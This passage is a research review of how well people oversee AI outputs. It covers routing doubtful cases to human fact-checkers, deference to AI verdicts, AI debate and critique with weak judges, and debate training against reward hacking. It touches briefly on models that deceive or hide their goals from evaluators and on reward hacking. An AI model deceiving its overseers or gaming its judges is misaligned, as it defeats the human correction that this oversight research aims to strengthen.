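It is less clear what the arguments improved. Participants who read them moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the researchers found no evidence that the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The arguments may simply have made people more sceptical. Scepticism helps when the model is wrong and should reduce accuracy when it is right, although Recchia and colleagues detected no such reduction. These participants' probability estimates were less accurate overall, and the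 comparison on cases where the AI was wrong was not planned in advance. Still, if the aim is to catch errors, more scepticism is worthwhile as long as it leads people to reject few correct answers.

Larger studies of people talking to chatbots show more benefit from assistance in general. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had 650 people answer MMLU questions on mathematics, physics or moral reasoning, some alone and some with a chatbot. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. When people tried a question alone and then again with the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

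Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed data from 667 people in that project. They estimate that Llama raised accuracy by 16 points and GPT-4o by 24, and that the people who were weakest alone gained the most. The gap between weaker and stronger people shrank by about 59%, though they note that stronger people may have had little room to improve. Their model also suggests that weaker people were no more likely than stronger ones to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. If that holds more widely, it is evidence against the fear that bad advice misleads weaker people most.

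People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not merely copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with 2021 data from Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people either solved problems alone or saw an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. On every question where that AI was wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that being able to converse with the AI explains the difference. They also find that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at solving problems alone, so the people who do best alone will not always do best with an AI.

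Conversation cannot be the whole explanation, because Recchia and colleagues' first experiment allowed it too, and people still got most of the AI-error cases wrong. The subject matter may be more important. Someone who knows school mathematics can check a step in a calculation, but someone who has never seen Lojban cannot check a claim about its grammar. The QuALITY result fits this explanation, since people there also had something to check against.

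Part of the improvement on questions the AI could not solve alone also came from the AI. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a model helped people correctly answer questions that it almost always got wrong when tested alone. In nearly half of these conversations, the model had given the person the right answer. Drawing a better answer out of a model is a useful skill, but it helps less when an overseer has to accept or reject an existing output.

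People using a good model can also do worse than the model does alone. On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. Most people had not copied the question closely, and many had left out information the model needed. When the way people asked the question kept GPT-4o from giving the correct answer, they never had the chance to judge it.

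### What changes with stronger models

All the models in these experiments are far weaker than those of late 2026. Anthropic's assistant dates from 2022 and got more than a third of the MMLU questions wrong even with the best prompting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each wrong on a quarter of the questions that Recchia and colleagues chose. The exact accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how people would do with a current model on the same questions.

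Non-experts would probably score higher today simply because the model would be right more often. But a stronger model also leaves fewer gaps that ordinary knowledge can fill, which removes most of what non-experts contributed in 2022. They would also be more tempted to defer to the model, and on any single question it would be more reasonable to do so.

Contradictions may also become a less useful warning sign. Many of the participants who caught GPT-3.5 in an error did so because it contradicted itself. A model that was mistaken but consistent, or deliberately deceptive, would not give them that clue. However, a stronger model might write better research questions than GPT-4 did, so that form of help may not fail as it did in the main experiment.

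A better model doesn't remove the problem of prior belief either. Recchia and colleagues expect the bias they saw to arise even when overseers haven't read the model's answer, as long as they can guess what it would be. For instance, an evaluator deciding whether a highly capable system is telling the truth about its own goals knows what the system will claim and has seen it be right about almost everything else.

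## Fact-checkers given an AI assistant

Ordinary people have a better chance of catching an AI's mistakes when fact-checking than when answering specialist questions, because they can look up a claim such as "phosphorus feeds algae" with a search engine. Fact-checking also lets researchers study help with finding evidence separately from help with judging it. Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of help and repeated the test as their raters gained experience.

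### The AI rater

The raters judged 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written in reply to real users. Three specially trained people had already checked each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human fact-checks. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict on each claim. If any claim was wrong, the whole sentence counted as inaccurate.

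The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on every sentence, threw out badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict. On average, about 33 runs were usable. If 20 of those 33 called a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

The AI rater was right more often than individual people (87.7% against 75.1%), so asking people to recheck everything might have made the results worse. Jain and colleagues instead accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 0.62 and used a majority vote of unassisted human raters for the rest. The vote decided only 280 sentences and was right on 71.3% of them, against 60.5% for the AI. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct sentences.

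People did better than the AI on these sentences because routing selects the cases that are hard for the AI, and those are only somewhat harder for people. The published figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept, so its accuracy was roughly 32 points lower on the doubtful ones. The human vote's accuracy was 11 to 16 points lower on them. This is a range because the paper puts the vote's accuracy over all sentences at 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix.

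Routing also limits how much the raters' competence matters. Overall accuracy would have been about 86% if they had guessed at random on the 280 sentences, and about 93.5% if they had been right every time. Weak raters can therefore lower accuracy only slightly, and even perfect ones could add less than six points to the AI's own score.

This is because the AI is sometimes confidently wrong. More than half of its errors (about 125 of 236) were in sentences it kept, so no person looked at them. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so routing might do slightly less well on new ones.

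### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were difficult for the AI. They divided their raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw different parts of its output, along with warnings that it could be misleading. The table compares three of the groups on the 280 doubtful sentences. Its figures are for individual raters, not majority votes.

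| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. The paper gives the unassisted group's overall accuracy as 69.3% in a chart and 67.3% in its appendix. Only 67.3% is consistent with the group's results on the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong, so evidence probably raised accuracy by six points rather than four.

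Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on the AI too much. They did best when it was right and worst when it was wrong. On the sentences the AI misjudged, they erred about 55% of the time, compared with 38.5% for unassisted raters.

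A simple model of deference reproduces these numbers. Suppose raters who see everything accept the AI's verdict unchecked 30% of the time, and otherwise judge as well as raters who see only the evidence. They would then be right 0.30 + 0.70 × 79.3% = 85.5% of the time when the AI is right, and 0.70 × 64.0% = 44.8% when it is wrong. The verdicts may have influenced real raters in subtler ways, but the results look much as they would if the verdicts had made raters somewhat more deferential and had little other effect.

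Google DeepMind had warned of this danger in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for making advanced AI safe. It said raters might always defer to an assistant that "spoon-fed" them an answer with a persuasive explanation.

If raters behave as they do in the table, those who see verdicts would have the higher average accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 74% of the time, and even then they would catch fewer of its errors. Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help worked better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident. A developer who compared displays by average accuracy over all sentences might therefore choose one that makes raters worse at catching mistakes.

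Raters who saw only search results, without selected quotations, did no better than those working alone, although they took longer than any other group. This suggests that the evidence group gained from the AI's choice of quotations and not just from spending more time on each sentence. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments also made no significant difference, though they may have ignored the arguments.

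It is less certain that evidence is harmless when the AI is wrong. The researchers counted a case as an AI error if the AI's final verdict was wrong, even if it had found good evidence and misread it. In such cases, a rater who saw only the quotations could still reach the right answer. Misleading quotations might do more harm, but the study did not test them separately.

### How much of the 91.3% came from evidence?

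Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 people to get enough votes per sentence. Majority votes were now right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Accuracy with routing reached 91.3% over the whole set, significantly better than the 89.3% for routing with unassisted raters.

But the unassisted votes came from the first round of the study, and people who had already taken part could join the evidence experiment. The researchers acknowledge that practice could have contributed to the higher score. A third round that tested assisted and unassisted raters at the same time suggests that it did. In that round, routing reached 90.3% with unassisted votes and 90.5% with evidence, a difference of about four sentences in 1,918.

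Most of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from better raters, so the 91.3% figure is a poor measure of what evidence adds to a routed system. The earlier result for individual raters isn't affected, because that experiment had its own unassisted group.

### The benefit after practice

By the third round, unassisted raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. With practice, their accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences rose from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1%. This was slightly higher than the 73.3% that raters with evidence, the best form of assistance, had achieved in the second round.

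Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence scores, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than raters working alone.

The 30% rule accounts for this too. If a rater who is right on 74.1% of sentences accepts an AI's verdict three times out of ten, and the AI is right on 60.5%, the rater's accuracy will drop to 0.70 × 74.1% + 0.30 × 60.5% = 70.0%. Deferring equally often would raise a weaker rater's accuracy from 50% to about 53%. Skilled raters lose more by deferring because the judgments they give up are better. If this explanation is correct, verdicts would help the weakest raters and harm the strongest even if everyone deferred equally often.

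The estimated benefit of evidence shrank between the rounds, but both estimates are uncertain enough that chance could explain the difference. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in the full display, which went from slightly helpful to clearly harmful. A ceiling effect is unlikely, since raters who were wrong on a quarter of the sentences had plenty of room to improve.

### Practice, drop-out or skill?

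The comparison between rounds measures change in a pool of raters, which can improve because its weaker members leave. Jain and colleagues did not report separate results for weak and strong individuals, so the study cannot show directly which of them gained more from the assistant.

Drop-out probably explains only part of the improvement. The second round had ten groups of about 80 active raters each, or roughly 800 in total, while the third-round experiments averaged 471 participants each. Even if these were the best 471 of the 800, and ability followed a bell curve, individual accuracy would need a standard deviation of about 11.5 percentage points for drop-out to produce the whole rise from 75.1% to 82.7%. Real drop-out is much less selective than that.

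If drop-out did matter, the third round would contain a larger share of raters who had been good from the start, so the result would have more to do with differences between people. If practice was the main cause, the result has more to do with experience, since someone who has checked hundreds of sentences may have learned to find the same evidence as the assistant, while a talented newcomer might still benefit from being given it.

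Familiarity with the assistant is another possible explanation. Many third-round raters could have used it before, and they were allowed to join more than one of the new experiments. Some may have learned search techniques from the AI's earlier examples and used them when working unassisted, which would make the assistant seem less useful.

If the appendix's figure of 84.7% for the first round is right, the accuracy of the majority vote rose by only about one point, to 85.8%, while individual accuracy rose by more than seven. That would suggest practice mostly reduced scattered mistakes, which voting cancels out anyway, and helped less with sentences that mislead most people. However, the third round had fewer votes per sentence, which would have hidden some of the improvement in the majority vote.

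To test whether motivation changed the benefit, Jain and colleagues also offered some second-round raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but it raised unassisted accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely significant increase. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw evidence were 3.5 points more accurate than those who worked alone, a gain that was not statistically significant. Without the bonus, the gain was six points.

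This fits the idea that assistance helps people less when they already do the job well, but the bonus changed people's effort, not their ability. The bonus also didn't stop raters from over-relying on the AI. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unassisted raters with the same bonus.

### Does assistance slow learning?

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people who use assistance still learn from practice, which matters if practice can replace assistance. In the study, 961 Americans judged whether news claims were true. One group used an AI system that gave a verdict with supporting sources, and another used a version that guided them through the evidence. A third group checked claims without the system, and a fourth read unrelated news.

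Both AI-assisted groups were right about 84% of the time, compared with 73% for people who searched by themselves and 59% for those who read unrelated news. Ten days later, everyone judged new claims without help. The assisted groups scored 59% and 61%, no better than the news readers' 61%, while the people who had searched by themselves scored 77%.

The poor result for the assisted groups is fairly convincing because the researchers randomly assigned people to those groups or to the unrelated news. It suggests that a single assisted session taught people nothing they could use on new claims, even when the system guided their reasoning instead of giving a verdict.

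The success of the people who searched by themselves is much less certain. Churina and colleagues recruited that group later, and only 45.8% returned after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Those who came back may have been unusually good at the task or interested in it. A 16-point lead is also large for one short session in which nobody learned which claims were true.

An experiment with logic puzzles also found somewhat less learning with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who could easily get AI help during practice later improved their rate of reward by 1.32 points, compared with 1.95 for people without AI. The difference was only marginally significant. All groups were about equally accurate at the end, but those who had easy access to help during practice solved the puzzles more slowly.

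Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what would happen to professional raters over months. But both give developers a reason to test raters without the assistant occasionally, because raters' assisted scores could stay high while their own skills fail to develop.

### Results by education

*CANDY* (2025) reports results by educational level, which is closer to a comparison of weak and strong overseers. Participants judged claims from Chinese fact-checking sources. They worked alone, with a search engine, with GPT-4o, or with GPT-4o connected to the web. The researchers separated claims from before and after November 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended. The table compares participants with an elementary school education and those at master's level.

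| Help | Older claims: elementary | Older claims: master's | Gap | Newer claims: elementary | Newer claims: master's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 73.0% | 14.7 | 61.7% | 72.7% | 11.0 |
| Web search | 68.7% | 85.7% | 17.0 | 72.3% | 82.0% | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 85.0% | 5.7 | 74.3% | 82.7% | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o with web | 81.0% | 87.7% | 6.7 | 76.7% | 86.7% | 10.0 |

GPT-4o narrowed the accuracy gap between the least and most educated groups. On older claims, it improved the least educated group's accuracy by 21 points and the most educated group's by 12. Web search helped both groups by similar amounts and did not consistently narrow the gap. Like the quoted evidence in Jain and colleagues' study, web search leaves the person to judge the claim.

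The most educated people still contributed more to the joint result. GPT-4o alone was right on 78% of the older claims. The least educated group scored little more than it would have by accepting every answer, while the most educated group beat the model by seven points. On newer claims, GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time, and the least educated group beat it by about 3 points and the most educated by about 12. The model narrowed the gap between the groups most where it was most reliable, as one would expect if the least educated group mainly followed it.

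These results are very tentative. The 12 people at each level were divided among four kinds of help, so each percentage in the table probably represents about three people. One unusually good or careless participant could change the pattern. The published scores also don't separate claims that GPT-4o judged correctly from those it got wrong, so they can't show how many of its errors each group caught.

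Confidence is an even less direct measure of skill. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answers improved accuracy by 6.4 percentage points less among people whose initial confidence was above the median than among the others. The more confident people may have known more and had less to gain, or they may have been too stubborn to take good advice.

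### Harder questions and a newer model

Some of the researchers behind this work have since left Google DeepMind to found a nonprofit. In *Sampura Research human AI complementarity for alignment*, they announce an initial grant of $11 million and plan to spend their first six months building better judges of AI behaviour, which could be people, AI systems or a combination.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, suggests that this will be difficult. It tested routing and assistance on 1,886 items, including science questions, long stories and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI rater was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the people were again paid online raters rather than specialists.

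Routing items to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI was wrong and the human vote right on just 8.9% of the items, which left little for people to correct. The AI's confidence was also a poor way to identify those items. On the transcripts that might involve deception, where human oversight may matter most, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so routing would send people a more or less arbitrary selection of cases.

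Xu and colleagues also showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the AI was least confident. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where raters improved by 17.4 points. On the questions it got wrong, their 5.3-point improvement was not statistically significant.

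Here the AI's suggestions did no measurable harm even when they were wrong, unlike the verdicts in the earlier study. One reason may be that the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Another is that these raters, working alone, were right on only 19.3% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 61.5% in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Bad advice can only lower someone's score on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, so it may appear harmless among weak overseers because they would have missed most of the AI's errors anyway. The non-experts whom Recchia and colleagues studied, who tended to defer to a chatbot, were in a similar position.

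## Judges of AI debates and readers of AI critiques

People who can't find an AI's mistake may still recognise it when someone points it out. Two oversight methods depend on this. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In critique, an AI looks for flaws in an output and reports them to a human reviewer. If recognising an error takes much less skill than finding it, both methods should help weak overseers a great deal. But an AI can also raise a false objection or argue well for a wrong answer, and the judge or reviewer has to notice when it does.

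### How debate works

The AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model each receive a different answer to defend. They write opening statements without seeing each other's, then attack the other side's case and defend their own over several rounds. A judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. A developer can then use the judge's decisions to train the model.

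AI debate is based on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An argument for a false answer must contain a flawed step somewhere, and an opponent who finds that step can point it out to the judge. The judge then only has to see that the step fails, rather than search the whole argument. If the assumption holds, training a model to win debates should teach it to avoid claims that an opponent could refute.

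Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask questions. Because one side of a debate always argues for a wrong answer, researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would therefore be right only 50% of the time, whereas someone who believes an ordinary chatbot does much better. A method can thus beat consultancy and still be no better than accepting a good model's answers.

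### Critique and invented errors

In critique, a model reads a task and a proposed output and lists any problems it finds, and a human reviewer then decides which are real. OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to critique computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. It also reports that models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers.

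CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

A reviewer's competence could matter a great deal when judging an AI's critiques of code without increasing the number of bugs caught. Suppose a critic reports 100 problems, 70 real and 30 invented. A reviewer who accepts everything catches 70 bugs and wrongly rejects 30 pieces of good code. A reviewer who can test the claims might accept 67 of the real problems and only 5 of the invented ones. Counting only bugs caught would make the careless reviewer look slightly better.

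McAleese and colleagues' main results compare people, models and teams of the two, but they don't compare experienced reviewers with new ones. They therefore don't show whether a new reviewer could filter the critic's reports as well as an experienced one.

### Judges who haven't read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with 19 people from New York University, including 12 members of its debate team. They took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

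Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and in 74% of the 96 consultancies with people. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy was 78% after debates and 80% after consultancies, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 used evidence poorly and was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges could often detect a dishonest consultant without an opponent's help.

No judge had read the story beforehand, so almost all of them started at about 50% accuracy, and a judge's gain from the debates is roughly their final accuracy minus 50%. The two best judges judged 36 debates between them and were right in all of them, a gain of about 50 percentage points. Everyone in the better half of judges reached at least 90%. If the other half judged as many debates as the better half, they averaged at most 78%, a gain of 28 points or less.

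Some of this difference must be luck, because the same debates were used to rank the judges and to score them. But two judges of average ability would get 36 debates in a row right only about once in 500 attempts, so skill probably played a part, even allowing for our picking the best two afterwards. Among people equally ignorant of the story, the better judges apparently gained more.

The judges' mistakes show where the assumption behind debate fails. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, they missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater played on a false intuition, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could answer the opening claims. The honest debater also contributed to the mistake in 46% of these debates by failing to use important evidence. These categories overlap, and the percentages are based on only about 25 debates.

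Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round before a judge can decide, which would prevent the hasty verdicts. An extra round might also matter in shorter debates. A single exchange of opposing arguments made no significant difference to Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, although it helped Recchia and colleagues' non-experts when the chatbot was wrong. However, an extra round won't necessarily help a judge who reads a sound refutation and doesn't recognise that it is sound.

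### Human and model judges compared

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the reading test with AI debaters and both human and model judges. They made the debaters more persuasive by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated best.

| Share of answers right | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
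|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and models, so the gap between them stayed at 12 points. Consultancy helped people by 18 points and models by 6. The models, which were the weaker judges, seem to have needed an opposing debater more because they were worse at getting the truth out of a single adviser. But the human judges may have had little room left to improve in debate, with a score already close to the 89% or more that Khan and colleagues expect from people who have read the story.

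GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model judge, was the most accurate whichever model was debating. None of the judges had the text, so this again suggests that better judges gain more from debate.

The human results don't cover weak judges. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who did best in a test phase, based on how closely their answers matched other people's and how well they explained their answers. The nine they dropped would have told us more about whether debate helps less competent people.

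The experiment supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least on this test. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive in general. Persuasive consultants, by contrast, made model judges less accurate.

### Missing information and missing skill

The judges in both reading experiments lacked information that the debaters could supply. A judge who wants to know whether a character lied needs the relevant passage, which a genuine quotation provides. Khan and colleagues chose this design so that their weaker judges would lack the text but otherwise be as capable as the debaters.

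By contrast, a judge who lacks skill may see every line of a proof and still not know whether it is valid. Further argument helps such a judge only if it reduces the problem to something they can check. For example, even a beginner can check a critic's claim that a sorting program fails on the list "3, 1, 2" by running it, but they may have to take on trust a claim that the program will be too slow on large inputs.

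Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models standing in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when researchers assigned the consultant a random answer to argue for. It compared less favorably with having the judge answer the question alone. Summarizing these results, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, note that when the debaters had no hidden information, debate gave little benefit over direct answers and could even reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

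This suggests that debate can make up for a judge's lack of skill only within a limited range of ability. A judge as good as the debaters has little to learn from them, and a very weak judge can't tell which side has the better argument.

### When a weak judge stops checking

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the clearest test of judges who lack skill. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and solution, then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the stronger model argued for its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer form of consultancy because the model didn't have to defend an assigned answer.

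Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's score for identifying right solutions with its score for identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't score high by approving everything. They also checked how often a correct verdict came from the judge working through the problem itself rather than summarising what the others had written.

| Judge and task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Verdicts checked, consultancy | Verdicts checked, debate |
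|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 65% | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 59% | 1.4 points* | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 52% | −0.2 points* | 67% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, logic | 29% | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 13% | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |

An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used simpler instructions, but remained significant.

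A judge's ability to solve the problems did not determine whether it gained from the critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself and still gained 14 points, although among the three programming judges only the strongest gained. Two conditions explain the pattern better: the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Both held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

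The two judges that gained nothing checked less when a critic was present, much as Jain and colleagues' raters deferred to the AI when they saw its verdicts. This did little harm here, probably because the critics were about as accurate as the judges they were paired with.

The experiment also confirms part of the reasoning behind critique, since the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings. But this was equally true where debate failed. Checking can be easier than solving and still be too hard for the judge, or the critic may add nothing to what the judge can already see.

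Where debate helped, it cut the share of wrong AI solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and hardly changed the share of right ones they rejected. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Later rebuttals added nothing measurable, so a single critique worked as well as a full debate.

### A weakened judge in training

Rebuttals did help weaker judges in another experiment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model on mathematics problems, with the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. In some versions, a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided, and in others the model being trained could also reply to the critic. To make the judge weaker still, the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning and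 limited its written response to fewer than 50 words.

The weakened judge's verdicts stayed accurate for longer with a critic than without one, and longer still when the solver could reply. The standard judge gained nothing from the reply. With both the critic and the reply, the weakened judge trained a solver almost as accurate as the one the standard judge trained with only a critic. More help narrowed the gap between the judges in this case, but with only a critic, the weakened judge was still much less reliable than the standard one.

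This result may differ from Elasky and colleagues' because the judges were weak in different ways. A capable model with no room to reason is like a competent person in a hurry, who can use a good argument but has no time to construct one. A small model may be unable to use the argument at all. Training may also explain the difference. It rewarded the critic for winning, so the critic objected more often, and a weak judge then needed the solver's reply more.

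Carro and colleagues also found that some weak model judges did much worse after reading a debate. They asked models to choose between two statements about science or technology before and after the debate. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48% right, about what it would have scored by guessing. The much stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. But Claude Sonnet 4, which also started at 85%, appeared to get worse, though that decline could be due to chance.

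By contrast, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found no advantage for the stronger judge. After debates about COVID-19 claims, the small model Qwen2.5-7B judged correctly 70.7% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%. Qwen scored 19 points lower after consultancies. The debaters had reference sources, so they could give a weak judge facts as well as arguments.

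### Human judges with different beliefs

Rahman and colleagues' main experiment had 68 human judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. For three rounds, GPT-4o argued either both sides of a claim (debate) or one side (consultancy), and the judges could ask questions.

| Share of answers right | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
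|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. The paper highlights a benefit of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare debate with consultancy. They differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges worse. When a consultant argued against a correct initial answer, mainstream judges abandoned it in 46 of 76 cases and sceptics in 25 of 64.

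The two groups started out about equally accurate, so they differed in belief rather than competence. But the comparison does show that people with sound general views can still be easy to mislead about a particular claim.

Carro and colleagues' human experiments come closer to comparing weak and strong judges, because participants' beliefs affected their accuracy. Participants first answered a question about a general fact, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Someone who thought no one had built a reliable supersonic aircraft would tend to misjudge a statement about how the United States had regulated them.

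In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. It rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with the wrong general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with the right one, though neither group's gain was significant by itself. People with the wrong belief started with an unusually low score compared with similar people in the other experiments, so regression to the mean may have exaggerated their gain.

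In two further experiments, people read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Pooling the answers people gave before discussion in all three experiments gives a sample of 324 judges. The numbers in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| General belief | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (143 people) | 28% | 44% | 34 of 103 (33%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |
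| Right (181 people) | 65% | 70% | 24 of 64 (38%) | 14 of 117 (12%) |

Debate narrowed the gap between the groups from 37 points to 26. Both groups corrected roughly a third of their wrong answers, but the misinformed group gained more because it started with more of them. Its members were also more likely to abandon a right answer. Many of those right answers may have been guesses, since they conflicted with what the person believed, and people give up guesses easily.

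Debate improved the accuracy of the weakest judges, who were misinformed, but they were still right less often than chance. They were not accurate enough for a developer to use as overseers.

Taking a majority vote among judges does not correct mistakes that most of them share. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges in threes and took the majority answer, accuracy across all groups rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, but it reached only 42% in groups where most members held the wrong general belief.

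### Confidence, rhetoric and newer debaters

People who are unsure of an answer may be more willing to learn from a debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, less confident judges gained about four points more than confident ones, but the difference could be due to chance. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who began with low confidence corrected 62% of their wrong answers after a debate, compared with 33% for those who began with high confidence. However, low confidence is only a rough sign of low ability.

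Judges may also differ in how well they resist rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side, sometimes the correct one, argued in a style meant to exploit common biases. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The 30% of judges who could later identify that side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%). But the researchers asked only after the verdict, so some judges may have named the side they had rejected.

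Newer AI debaters seem to have improved the average result for human judges. In 2023, GPT-4's debates were no better than its consultancies, but debates between later models beat consultancies in experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues. Carro and colleagues found a significant improvement after debate but not after consultancy. The tasks and judges also differed between studies, so better debaters may not fully explain the improvement.

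There is less evidence that newer debaters have changed which judges benefit. None of the main results from these later human experiments divide judges by a separate test of reasoning or judging skill. The judges' disadvantage was also mostly a lack of facts, which the debaters could supply. The closest evidence about people who have all the facts but can't follow the reasoning still comes from model judges. Some of these models did not use a critic's objections even when they were given the whole problem.

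## Doctors reading images with AI advice

Medical researchers can test the same doctors with and without AI advice on similar cases, and check their answers against an expert diagnosis. They also know how much training each doctor has had, which researchers seldom know about online raters.

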